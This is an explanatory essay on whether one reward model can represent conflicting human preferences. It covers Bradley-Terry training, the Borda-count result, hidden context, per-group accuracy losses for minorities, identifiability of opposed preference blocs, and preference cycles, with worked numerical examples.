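# Can one reward model represent conflicting preferences, or must it average them away?

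## What does it mean for one model to represent conflicting preferences?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a language model's response and returns one number, which stands in for a human judge's approval. Developers use reward models because training a chatbot takes far more judgements than people can supply, and because people find it easier to recognise a good answer than to define one in advance. The people whose judgements are used to train the reward model often disagree, but the model still returns only one number per response.

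Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, describe the usual worry that fitting one reward model compresses many people's judgements into "a single majoritarian compromise". Whether it must do so depends on what "one model" means. If it means one score for each response, the same for everybody, the model cannot rank two responses in opposite orders for people who disagree. If it means one network, the model can do this when its input includes something about the user, because it can then give the same response different scores for different users.

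### How a reward model learns from comparisons

The training data usually consist of comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard construction: take a pretrained language model, attach a small linear layer to its internal representation of the last token, and read off a single number, r(x, y), for prompt x and response y. Training then relies on the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption from 1950s statistics about how scores produce choices:

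P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The margin is A's score minus B's. A margin of zero gives each response an even chance of being preferred, a margin of 2 gives A about an 88% chance, and a negative margin makes B more likely to be preferred. Comparisons with a margin of zero form the decision boundary, which separates the cases where the model ranks A higher from those where it ranks B higher. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change the probabilities, and a score has no meaning on its own.

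For each comparison, the loss that training tries to reduce is

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The loss is close to zero when the chosen response scores far higher than the rejected one, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and larger when the rejected response scores higher. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that with a linear score, minimizing this loss is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. They also point out that the formula has no term for who made the choice, so it assumes that all annotators share one preference mechanism.

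Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. In best-of-N selection, which *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines formally, a language model writes N responses and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, whereas reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. Other reward models, called generative, write a verdict in words; *RRC* (2026) treats generative and scoring models as the two mainstream types. The experiments on conflicting preferences mostly concern scoring models.

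### Eighty people and twenty

Suppose that 100 people compare the same two responses to the same prompt. Eighty always choose A and twenty always choose B. The model receives the 100 choices without names. As a function of the margin m, its average loss is

−0.8 log σ(m) − 0.2 log σ(−m)

The slope of this curve is σ(m) − 0.8, so the loss is lowest where σ(m) = 0.8, or m = log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. The loss there is 0.50, and more data of the same kind would not lower it.

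This margin describes the population exactly, giving A an 80% chance, but it is a much worse guide to what each person wants. Because the margin is positive, the model picks A for everyone, which is right for all of the majority and none of the minority, or 80% of people overall. If the split had been 51 to 49, the best margin would have been only 0.04, but the model would still have picked A. The minority's size can still be recovered from the size of the margin, but any procedure that uses only the sign, as best-of-N does, turns an average of probabilities into a majority vote.

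Reinforcement learning is less abrupt. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the ideal outcome, in which the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(β × score), where β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. If A and B start out equally likely, β = 1 produces A and B at odds of 4 to 1, the same as the split among the hundred people. At β = 2 the odds are 16 to 1, and at β = 5 they are 1,024 to 1. Even at β = 1, each of the twenty people who prefer B gets A four times in five, because the model samples its response without regard to who is asking.

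If the network also receives the user's group as an input, it can return a margin of +3 for a member of the majority and −3 for a member of the minority. The average loss falls from 0.50 to 0.05, and accuracy rises to 100% in both groups. With people this consistent, the loss keeps falling as the margins grow, so in practice regularisation or the end of training fixes their size. One network now represents both preferences, in the sense that its decision boundary lies in a different place for each group.

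Nobody could tell from the 100 anonymous choices that there are two groups, because a hundred undecided people who each pick A four times in five would produce the same data on average. More generally, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) state in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that without annotators' identities, infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences fit the same proportions. The Bradley-Terry model corresponds to the hundred undecided people, who all share one scale of quality but judge it with some randomness.

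### Three obstacles

A model can fail to represent a minority preference because the input lacks the necessary information, because the network cannot compute the required function, or because training did not find weights that would have worked. People who write about "averaging" often confuse these causes, though fixing one may not help with another.

In the example of the hundred people, the model is missing an input. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgement but does not reach the model. They imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose users are mostly (say 80%) from high-income families. Most of these users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention it less. This benefits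 the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who need the grant. A larger network would not help, because when two users send the same words, the model receives the same input twice and must return the same score. The remedy is to give the model information about the user, which is called conditioning.

A reward model can receive each user's identity and still rank responses the same way for everyone. This happens if the score is the sum of one term for the response and another for the user, because the user's term cancels when two responses are compared. To represent conflicting preferences, the score has to depend on how the two inputs interact. A model's form can also cause errors when annotators agree. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem showing that, when scores are linear in fixed features, the fitted model can rank one response higher even though every annotator prefers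 the other. One set of parameters has to fit all the comparisons at once, and the unanimous one is outweighed by comparisons that count for more in the total. A larger or differently built network fixes such cases.

Training can also fail to find a solution that the network could represent. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, tested reward models that do receive information about the user. In one of their datasets, DSP, three minority preference types each account for 5% of users, and two majority types account for the rest. Two methods, VPL and GPO, predicted minority users' choices correctly 31% and 34% of the time, compared with 77% and 78% for majority users. Both minority figures are below the 50% expected from random guessing, which suggests that the models were predicting majority preferences for users who held the opposite ones.

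These two results alone would not show that training is at fault, since the methods also differ in architecture. A third method, P-RLHF, allows a cleaner comparison. It reached 70% accuracy on the same minority users. When Zhao and colleagues kept its architecture but changed the training procedure, with group labels available only during training, minority accuracy rose to 74% and majority accuracy stayed at about 78.5%. Ordinary training had therefore missed better weights that the P-RLHF architecture allowed. They attribute this to the loss, which adds up over all comparisons, so that common preferences supply more of the training signal and make it more consistent. Developers can change the training procedure by giving rare groups more weight, or by training specialists, each on one group's preferences, and combining them. They can combine the specialists by averaging their weights (merging)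 or by training one network to reproduce their outputs (distillation).

### Conflict, difference and error

Two groups conflict when they give opposite answers to the same comparison, and merely differ when they judge different kinds of prompts. HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, contains both situations. In one part annotators judged which response was more helpful, and in the other which was less harmful. If the first part held only cooking questions and the second only requests for weapons, a single score could satisfy both, because the prompt alone would show which standard applied. But when the model has to rank a detailed answer to a dangerous request against a refusal, helpfulness favours the answer, harmlessness favours the refusal, and the data do not show which standard the annotator was using. Good performance on groups that merely differ is therefore weak evidence that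 a single model can handle groups that conflict.

Some apparent conflict is only error, and estimates of how much vary with the researcher's starting point. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the individual annotations behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, excluding pairs where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. In samples of these disagreements that the researchers classified by hand, response length played a part in 38% for MultiPref and 44% for HelpSteer2. Factual mistakes and other faults in the responses, which annotators may overlook or weigh differently, played a part in 14% and 24%. Expertise does not remove the problem, and *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that the two screened experts assigned to each MultiPref item disagree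 50.1% of the time.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates the share of "noisy" preferences at 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, another public dataset. If errors on that scale were random, the labels in SHP would be barely more informative than coin tosses. A good part of this estimated noise is probably disagreement rather than error.

Asking the same people again helps separate the two. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, distinguish an annotator's stable tendencies, which recur from one trial to the next, from one-off slips due to fatigue or distraction. If we repeat the 80/20 survey, two real groups will split the same way, with the same people on each side. A hundred undecided people will also split about 80 to 20, but with different people among the twenty.

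Such repeats are rare in preference data. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged 75 comparisons again after three days and chose the same response in 68% of them. Agreement was 74% where they had called one response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small and the task unusual (the responses drew on participants' own stored memories), but such inconsistency limits how accurately any model can predict the labels. If each person has a fixed preference and reports it correctly with the same probability p each time, 68% agreement implies p = 0.8, so a model that predicted everyone's true preference would match only 80% of the labels.

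Annotators who answer consistently may still be answering different questions. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) observe that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Both would give the same answers if asked again, and clearer instructions might remove their disagreement. Inconsistency can also affect the results. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

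### Measuring faithfulness

Since raw scores have no absolute meaning, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons held back from training, by its calibration and by the behaviour it leads to. When preferences conflict, accuracy has to be broken down by group. In the DSP experiment, a standard Bradley-Terry model without user information was right 72% of the time overall, but 79% of the time for the majority and 31% for the minority.

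Accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin, while calibration measures how well the model matches the split of opinion. Calibration can be applied to probabilities or to rankings. Judged by its probabilities, the model with a margin of 1.39 is perfectly calibrated, since it predicts 80% for A and 80% of people choose A. Halpern and colleagues' pairwise calibration applies to the rankings given by a weighted set of reward functions. Its error is the squared gap between the weighted share of functions that rank A above B and the share of annotators who do, averaged over pairs. With a single function, the first share can only be 0 or 1, so the error in the example is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and on an even split it would be 0.25. Two functions with opposite rankings and weights of 0.8 and 0.2 reduce the error in the example to zero. Accuracy per group is still necessary because neither kind of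 calibration measures whether the model predicts the right preference for each person.

For a model that combines specialists, a further measure is the recovered share, the part of a specialist's advantage over the pooled model that survives the combination:

recovered share = (combined accuracy − pooled accuracy) / (specialist accuracy − pooled accuracy)

All three accuracies refer to the same group's comparisons. If the pooled model is right 60% of the time for a minority, the specialist 80% and the combined model 65%, the recovered share is 5/20, or 25%. A negative share means the combined model is less accurate for the minority than the pooled model. The ratio is erratic when the specialist is only a point or two ahead of the pooled model. It should also be reported with the other group's accuracy, because a plain copy of the minority specialist would have a recovered share of 100%, but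 in the DSP experiment that specialist was right for the majority only 49% of the time.

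## What does a single score learn when people disagree?

When people split 80/20 between two responses, a pooled reward model can learn a margin that reproduces the split exactly. With more responses, it usually gets some splits wrong because there are more pairs than scores to adjust (ten responses have ten scores but form 45 pairs). Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that, under fairly general conditions, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by a voting rule called Borda count.

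### The Borda theorem

A response's Borda count is its average chance of beating the alternatives when a randomly chosen person does the comparing. For response a among n responses,

Borda(a) = (1/n) × the sum of P(a preferred to b) over all responses b

where a comparison of a response with itself counts as half a win. According to the theorem, the trained model scores a above b exactly when a has the higher Borda count. Hidden context, such as who made each judgement, affects the ranking only through these averages.

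The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a score function that can give each response any value. It also assumes that the loss has a minimum at finite scores, which a small penalty on large scores guarantees.

Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Each cell below gives the share of people who prefer the row's response to the column's, followed by the share the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model predicts.

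| | against A | against B | against C | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.60 / 0.42 | 0.60 / 0.78 | 1.2 / 1.2 |
| B | 0.40 / 0.58 | – | 1.00 / 0.82 | 1.4 / 1.4 |
| C | 0.40 / 0.22 | 0.00 / 0.18 | – | 0.4 / 0.4 |

Most people prefer A to B, and most prefer A to C, but B wins the most comparisons overall because everybody prefers it to C. The fitted scores are 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. These scores correctly predict each option's total wins, but they predict the wrong split of preferences for every pair.

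The proof relies on the matching totals. At the minimum of the loss, the slope with respect to each score is zero. For response A, that slope is the sum, over A's opponents, of A's predicted chance of winning minus its actual chance, so A's predicted and actual totals must be equal. A response with score t has a predicted total of σ(t − r(c)) summed over all responses c, which is the same increasing function of t for every response. A response with a higher actual total must therefore have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation behind this argument to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on ranking tournament players.

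The example only partly supports the worry about a "majoritarian compromise". The score is a compromise, but the 40% changed its outcome. Borda count favours responses that many people find acceptable over responses that a narrower majority likes best, and critics object that it therefore favours bland ones.

It also makes the choice between A and B depend on C, which nobody ranks first. If annotators compared only A and B, A would win. Halpern and colleagues give a version of the theorem that doesn't require uniform sampling, in which a response's count is its average chance of beating the sampled responses. If A and B are equally common in the example, B ranks first once C makes up more than 20% of the sampled responses. A language model writes the responses, and it may produce many paraphrases of one answer and few of another. The number of paraphrases can then change the ranking, although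 that number reflects nobody's preferences. One remedy gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates, but the developer must then decide which responses are similar.

Halpern and colleagues report that many developers collect several judgements of each pair and keep only the majority's verdict. Training on these labels instead ranks responses by the number of pairwise contests they win, which is Copeland's rule. A wins both of its contests, so it now ranks first. A 51/49 split has the same effect on training as a 99/1 split, so the size of the minority no longer affects the margin.

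Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If slightly more than a third of A's supporters pretend to prefer C to B, B's total drops below 1.2 and A wins.

### How much people care

Borda count does not reflect how strongly people feel. In the college-admissions example, suppose that mentioning the Pell Grant lowers utility by one unit for each of the 80% of users with high incomes and raises it by twenty units for each of the 20% who need the grant. The expected utility (the average over all users) is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = +3.2, which favours mentioning it. But four in five users choose the response that doesn't mention it, so a reward model trained on their comparisons ranks that response higher. A model fitted by least squares to numerical ratings would learn the expected utility instead, if people reported their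 utilities accurately.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' formula for a response's Borda count replaces each person's utility for the response with its percentile among that person's utilities for all the responses, then averages over people. Percentiles run from 0 to 1 for everyone, so a student who cannot afford college without the grant has no more influence than one who finds the information slightly tedious. This also prevents a small group with extreme preferences from dominating the result. Ranking by Borda count matches ranking by average utility when people's deviations from the average utility are random and follow the same distribution for every response, but the two rankings can differ when some responses are more divisive than others.

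In a small simulation, the researchers numbered the alternatives from 0 to 1. Everyone valued an alternative a below 0.8 at a. Above 0.8, half the population valued it at 2a and the other half at 0, so its average utility was still a. The Borda count calculated from this set-up falls from 0.90 just below 0.8 to 0.45 just above it. The learned scores followed the Borda count closely, and so ranked the divisive alternatives below many that had a lower average utility.

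No algorithm can recover expected utility from comparisons alone. Suppose that in one population, half the people gain 3 units of utility from B relative to A and the other half lose 1. In a second population, half gain 1 and half lose 3. Both populations split evenly between A and B, but B is better on average in the first and worse in the second. Any method that uses only the choices must give both populations the same ranking, so it will be wrong about at least one of them.

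How much utility this can lose depends on how consistently people choose. Halpern and colleagues describe a bound for people whose utilities lie between 0 and 1 and whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with the utility difference multiplied by a factor η. When η is large, people almost always choose the response they value more, even if the difference is small. If the system always returns the response with the highest learned score, then in the worst case the best achievable average utility can be roughly η or more times the actual average. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a factor below about η/2, so part of the loss comes from the data and part from the Borda rule.

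Differences between people are only one source of hidden context. In HH-RLHF, the hidden context is whether the annotator was judging helpfulness or harmlessness. Models that Siththaranjan and colleagues trained on the original data could infer the standard from the prompt, because most harmlessness prompts were attempts to elicit harmful behaviour and most helpfulness prompts were ordinary requests. The two sets of judgements used different standards but did not conflict. To create a conflict, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite standard.

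They then tested reward models based on Llama-2-7B on 187 pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. A model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of pairs, a model trained only on harmlessness in 3.7%, and a model trained on both in 25.1%. On ordinary helpfulness comparisons, the three were right 72.6%, 49.5% and 68.2% of the time, respectively. Training on both kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness, but the resulting model favored harmful responses almost seven times as often as the one trained only on harmlessness. The exact figures matter less than the pattern because the labels were noisy: GPT-3.5 agreed with the human annotators only 63% of the time when it applied the same standard.

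### A lower bound for each group

The Borda theorem describes the ranking that pooled training produces, but not how far that ranking is from what a particular group wants. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) derive a lower bound on that distance.

Suppose that in one comparison, 95% of the majority prefer A, but only 5% of the minority do. The total variation distance between the groups is then the difference between these two probabilities, 0.90. If the minority makes up 20% of the population, 77% of people prefer A overall. A model that predicts 77% is off by 0.72 for the minority and 0.18 for the majority. Each group's error equals the distance between the groups multiplied by one minus that group's share of the population: 0.90 × 0.8 for the minority and 0.90 × 0.2 for the majority.

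The first result turns this gap in probabilities into a gap in parameters:

‖φ − φ_u‖ ≥ ε(1 − η_u) / 4D

Here φ stands for the parameters of the pooled score, φ_u for the parameters that would fit group u, and η_u for the group's share of the data (unrelated to the η above). ε measures how distinctive the group is. With two groups, it is the total variation distance between them. With more, it is u's distance from a chosen reference group minus the largest distance of any other group from that reference. The bound applies only if this difference is positive, that is, if u is an outlier. D is the maximum length of the feature vectors that describe responses. Predicted probabilities can change by at most 4D for each unit of change in the parameters, which explains the denominator.

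A second theorem extends the result to the language model that developers train with the score. It concerns the alignment gap: how much worse this language model does by group u's own standard, after subtracting the penalty for drifting from the starting model, than one trained for group u alone. The published bound is

alignment gap ≥ λ / (64β²LD²) × ε(1 − η_u)

In this formula, β is the weight of the drift penalty, so a larger β means a weaker push towards high scores. λ measures how much the features vary in the direction where they vary least, and is zero if any feature is redundant. L is one divided by the smallest probability that the language model gives to any response.

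The formula contains a slip. Its proof squares the parameter gap from the first result, so the last factor should be ε²(1 − η_u)², and L should also be squared. Both corrections make the bound smaller. The bound was already tiny for realistic models, because a language model gives most possible texts a minute probability, which makes L enormous. The theorem is therefore evidence that a gap exists and of what it depends on, but not that the gap is large.

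Its conditions are also restrictive. The score must be linear in fixed features, the data must be unlimited, and the number of groups must be finite. The proof also assumes that the fitted score reproduces the pooled split on every comparison, but even the best possible score for A, B and C above does not.

Group size has a limited effect on this bound. As a group shrinks from half the population to almost nothing, 1 − η_u rises only from 0.5 to 1, so the error in the predicted probability at most doubles. Accuracy can change much more abruptly because it depends on the sign of the margin.

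### The 2024 experiments

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested pooled training with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 that they trained to write film reviews. They simulated a group in which 80% preferred the more positive of two reviews and 20% preferred the shorter one. After reinforcement learning with a single pooled score, the model's reviews were very positive but did not reflect the preference for brevity.

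This result is weaker evidence of an unavoidable conflict than it looks. The majority cared only about sentiment and the minority only about length, and a review can be both positive and short, so a single score could have rewarded both. The study's alternative method, which trains against a mixture of reward models, produced one GPT-2 model whose reviews were positive and concise.

Their second experiment used a larger model, Tulu2-7B, and groups with more directly opposed tastes. GPT-4 simulated annotators who preferred answers a primary-school pupil could understand and others who preferred answers only a PhD student in the field could understand. The researchers varied the ratio of the two groups in the training data and measured a single reward model's accuracy on each group. The last column below, calculated from their figures, is the average accuracy weighted by each group's share.

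| Majority to minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

Minority accuracy falls by 28 points between the first row and the last, while the weighted average hardly changes, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would not notice this. Most of the fall happens as soon as one group outnumbers the other two to one.

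Language models trained with these scores showed a similar pattern. With GPT-4 as the judge and a 10:1 ratio, the majority preferred the new model's answers to the original Tulu model's 55% of the time. The minority preferred them only 45% of the time, so training had apparently made the model worse for them. In two other pairs of groups, the minority figures were 46% and 45%. Each test used just 50 prompts, too few to show clearly that any one figure is below 50%, although all three fell below it.

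### What is impossible?

Chakraborty and colleagues call their theorem an impossibility result for alignment with a single reward. It shows that one score, identical for all users, cannot match several different scores at once. The bound no longer applies once the network receives the user's group as an input. The theorem therefore concerns missing information, one of the three obstacles, and sets no limit on what one network can represent.

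It also doesn't explain all of the minority's losses in the experiment. In the 1:1 condition, a single score with no user information was right about 67% of the time for one group and 70% for the other. If the groups had given opposite answers to every test comparison, those two figures could not have added up to more than 100%. The groups must have agreed on many comparisons or judged different ones. The same kind of network could therefore learn a single score that served both groups reasonably well. Training on the 10:1 data instead lowered accuracy for the minority by 28 points and raised it for the majority by 5. This happened because of how the pooled loss weights people, and a developer who knew the groups could change the weights.

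### Two opposed blocs or many undecided people

Developers often do not know the groups. The hundred anonymous choices between A and B could not reveal them, and collecting anonymous choices about many other pairs does not always reveal them either. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove this with a population in which half the people weigh every feature of a response in the opposite way to the other half. If a member of one half prefers A with probability σ(x), a member of the other half does so with probability σ(−x). These probabilities add up to 1, so every comparison splits 50/50, just as it would if everyone chose by tossing a coin.

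The argument also applies to groups of unequal size. Suppose 80% of people hold one set of preferences and 20% hold the exact opposite. On every pair, the minority's choices cancel out those of an equal number of people in the majority. The pooled data look the same as data from a population in which 60% hold the majority's preferences and 40% have no preference. A reward model that follows the majority goes against the preferences of 20% of people in the first population, but of nobody in the second.

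*Position*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, treats this as a basic flaw in training on aggregate feedback, because when subgroups conflict, no number of pooled comparisons can determine both the sizes of the groups and what each wants. In one of its simulations, two groups held opposite preferences about five attributes of a response, and the fitted parameters came out close to zero. The model's predictions were typically off by about 9 percentage points on the pooled data (a mean squared error of 0.008) but by about 25 points within the groups (0.06 to 0.07). The paper proposes that researchers who claim to represent several groups should disclose the groups' composition, report results within each group, estimate how much the data leave undetermined, and test how far their conclusions depend on the assumed mix of groups.

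An experiment by Chidambaram and colleagues shows the same cancellation in a language model. They simulated three personality types that chose between phrases describing behaviour. Two types, each 30% of the population, had exactly opposite preferences, and the remaining 40% cared about other traits. They trained a single model directly on everyone's choices, without a separate reward model but under the same Bradley-Terry assumption. It was right 53% and 51% of the time for the opposed types, close to guessing, and 67% for the third. The opposed preferences cancelled, so the model learned the preferences that remained instead of simply adopting those of the largest group.

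### What linked comparisons can recover

The identifiability argument depends on treating each comparison as if it came from a different person. Two answers known to come from the same person contain more information. If preferences are firm, asking each person about two pairs that test the same taste can distinguish the two populations that pooled data cannot. In the population with blocs of 80% and 20%, 80% of people give the majority's answer twice, 20% give the minority's answer twice, and nobody gives one of each. In the population with 60% supporters and 40% undecided, the figures are 70%, 10% and 20%.

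In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) represent each person's preferences as a vector and prove what a developer can learn about the distribution of these vectors across the population. One comparison per person is enough to find the average vector, and therefore the response with the highest average utility when every person's vector is scaled to the same length. It does not reveal how widely people are spread around that average. Two comparisons per person identify the entire distribution, including any opposing groups. One comparison per person is also enough to do this if people can indicate when their preference is strong.

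This answers the claim that no amount of comparison data could reveal the blocs, but only under favourable conditions. Utilities must be linear in the features of a response. The developer must be able to sample a large population and choose the questions freely, producing pairs of responses that differ in any desired direction. Existing datasets rarely meet these conditions, and Ge and colleagues note that developers typically discard annotators' identities. Without those identities, hundreds of judgments from one person look the same as single judgments from hundreds of people. Keeping an anonymous identifier for each annotator would show which judgments came from the same person.

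Chidambaram and colleagues are more pessimistic about two-way comparisons and recommend asking people to choose the best of three responses. Their proof that two-way comparisons fail covers only one per person, so it does not contradict the result for two per person. A third option helps distinguish opposed blocs from undecided people. If one response is very formal, one very casual and one in between, two opposed blocs will mostly choose the extremes, while undecided people will choose all three equally often. One best-of-three choice per person identifies the distribution of preferences, under mild conditions on the variety of the questions and if the questions people receive do not depend on their preferences.

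Identifying a distribution in principle is much easier than learning it from a real dataset. In the personality experiment, Chidambaram and colleagues also used a method that sorts people into types and trains a model for each. When each person made one two-way choice, the best-matching models were right 52% and 55% of the time for the two opposed types. With one three-way choice, accuracy rose to 58% for both, still well below the 76% and 77% reached by models trained on plentiful data labeled with the true types.

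Even a perfect estimate of the distribution would describe the population, not the individual user. A developer could learn from it that 20% of users want the opposite of what the rest want, but not which users they are. Chidambaram and colleagues show that, to determine one person's preferences from two-way comparisons, the number of sufficiently varied comparisons from that person has to grow with the number of parameters in the reward model.

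## Would a larger or richer model solve the problem?

A larger network cannot make up for an input that leaves out the user. In the example of the hundred people, a model with one adjustable number already reaches the lowest possible average loss, 0.50.

Size could still matter in two ways. A pooled model that compares many responses may predict some of the splits wrongly, and better features might correct those errors. A model that receives the user's identity needs capacity to store many people's preferences.

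### Two sources of error in a pooled score

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) studies the pooled case. It divides a reward model into an encoder, which turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers called features, and a score head, which turns the features into a score. Two responses with the same features must get the same score.

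They compare such a model with an ideal predictor that knows, for every pair of responses, the exact share p of people who prefer the first. The excess loss is the model's average loss minus the ideal predictor's, which is 0.50 in the example. A model with zero excess loss can therefore still be wrong for every member of a minority.

For a given pair, let q be the average of p over all pairs that look the same to the model, which is the best prediction anyone could make from the features alone. Write KL(a‖b) for the extra loss from predicting b when the true share is a:

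KL(a‖b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b))

Then, averaging over pairs,

excess loss = KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖σ(margin))

The first term, the embedding loss, is the loss from features that treat different responses as the same. The second, the agreement cost, is the loss from reducing the remaining predictions to one score per response. The split is exact because the model makes a single prediction for all pairs with the same features, so only their average share, q, affects the second term. Adding new features to the old ones never increases the embedding loss. It can increase the agreement cost, because responses that used to share a score now form separate pairs, and one score per response may be unable to fit them all.

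Dong and colleagues illustrate this with three responses, where y1 beats y2, y2 beats y3, and y3 beats y1, each with probability 2/3. Three equally large groups would produce these probabilities if their rankings were y1 > y2 > y3, y2 > y3 > y1, and y3 > y1 > y2. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the pooled preferences form a preference cycle, or Condorcet cycle.

To predict 2/3, a Bradley-Terry model needs a margin equal to the log-odds, log((2/3)/(1/3)) = log 2 = 0.69. The three log-odds add up to 3 log 2, or 2.08. But the three margins must add up to zero, whatever the scores are:

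(r1 − r2) + (r2 − r3) + (r3 − r1) = 0

So no three scores can fit all three pairs. The best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for each pair, which leaves an excess loss of KL(2/3‖1/2) = 0.057.

Now suppose that the features of y1, y2 and y3 are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A model that sees only the first number cannot tell y1 from y3. Since y2 loses to one of them two-thirds of the time and beats the other two-thirds of the time, the best prediction from this feature is also 50% for every pair. The losses, averaged over the three pairs, are:

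| Features the model sees | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number only | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Both numbers | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

The second feature turns one kind of loss into the other and leaves the total unchanged.

### How common are cycles?

Even when pooled preferences don't form a cycle, a reward model's scores may be unable to match them exactly. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with 60% support, scores that predict 60% for the first two pairs must predict 69% for the third. A cycle is worse because no scores can match even the direction of every majority preference. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that some reward model can match the majority on every pair if and only if there is no cycle. Bradley-Terry training may not find that model,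 because it ranks responses by Borda count.

They also prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows, if at least three annotators draw their rankings at random and every ranking has some chance of being drawn. With three annotators, three responses and all rankings equally likely, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (5.6%) produce a cycle. More responses create more sets of three in which a cycle can occur. Ten responses contain 120 such sets, of which between six and seven are cyclic on average. But the theorem only makes at least one cycle almost certain, and that cycle may affect few comparisons. Real annotators also agree much more than random rankings do, because almost everyone ranks a sensible answer above gibberish.

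### Can richer features make the total worse?

Dong and colleagues conclude that both the smallest and the largest representations can be suboptimal. Their main support is a lower bound on the excess loss:

excess loss ≥ 2e + (ℓ²/2) × C

Here e is the average squared gap between p and q. C is the frequency of cycles that are visible through the features and have at least 50% + δ support at every step, with less weight on more lopsided preferences. ℓ is the log-odds of 50% + δ. As the features get richer, e falls and a lower bound on C rises.

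This doesn't show that the loss itself rises. A score head can ignore extra features, so any score available to the poorer model is also available to the richer one, and the lowest achievable excess loss cannot increase. Substituting the study's bound on C into the formula gives a constant minus at least 22 times e, a lower bound that rises as the features improve. This lower bound shows that cycles leave some loss that no representation can remove, but the loss can still fall as the bound rises.

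The bound also applies only to scores that never predict a more lopsided split than q, which the study calls a mild condition. The best-fitting score in the earlier 60/40 example violates this condition, since it predicts that 78% will prefer A to C when the true share is 60%.

The experiments measure the two terms directly. In the synthetic experiment, several types of annotator share a common ranking but also have circular tastes that differ from type to type. The features are binary codes, and the model receives the first few digits. The other experiments use real preferences: ratings of jokes (Jester), rankings of types of sushi (Sushi) and human judgements of chatbot dialogues (MT-Bench). Their features come from a small pretrained sentence encoder. In all four datasets, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the number of dimensions increased. The total was "often minimized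 at an intermediate dimension". The researchers repeated the test on Jester and Sushi with a second encoder.

Since the best achievable total cannot rise when features are nested, an intermediate minimum has to come from how the researchers obtained the scores. They grouped items with identical features and fitted one score per group by gradient descent with a shrinking step size. At a higher dimension, they could always have matched the old total by giving each subgroup the score of its old group. If the total went up, the procedure either stopped short of the best scores or minimised a slightly different loss. Overfitting in the usual sense does not explain the rise, because they measured the loss on the full dataset and not on new comparisons. In a version for DPO, which trains the language model directly on comparisons, they kept the language model fixed and averaged its implied scores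 within each group, so nothing was refitted as the dimension changed.

None of these experiments compares large reward models of different sizes. A modern reward model has thousands of features and can tell almost any two texts apart, so its embedding loss should already be close to zero. If so, making the model larger would not change the agreement cost. Larger models mostly help developers by predicting better on texts the model has not seen, a benefit the theory leaves out because it assumes that p is known. The results support the claim that a richer pooled model cannot remove disagreement, but they do not give developers a reason to choose a smaller one.

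The study's warning about joint training also needs qualifying. The researchers alternated for ten rounds between fitting a score and shifting the data towards high-scoring responses, and the total loss rose. This resembles repeatedly retraining on a language model's own improving output, which differs from training an encoder and a score head together on a fixed dataset.

### Scoring pairs instead of responses

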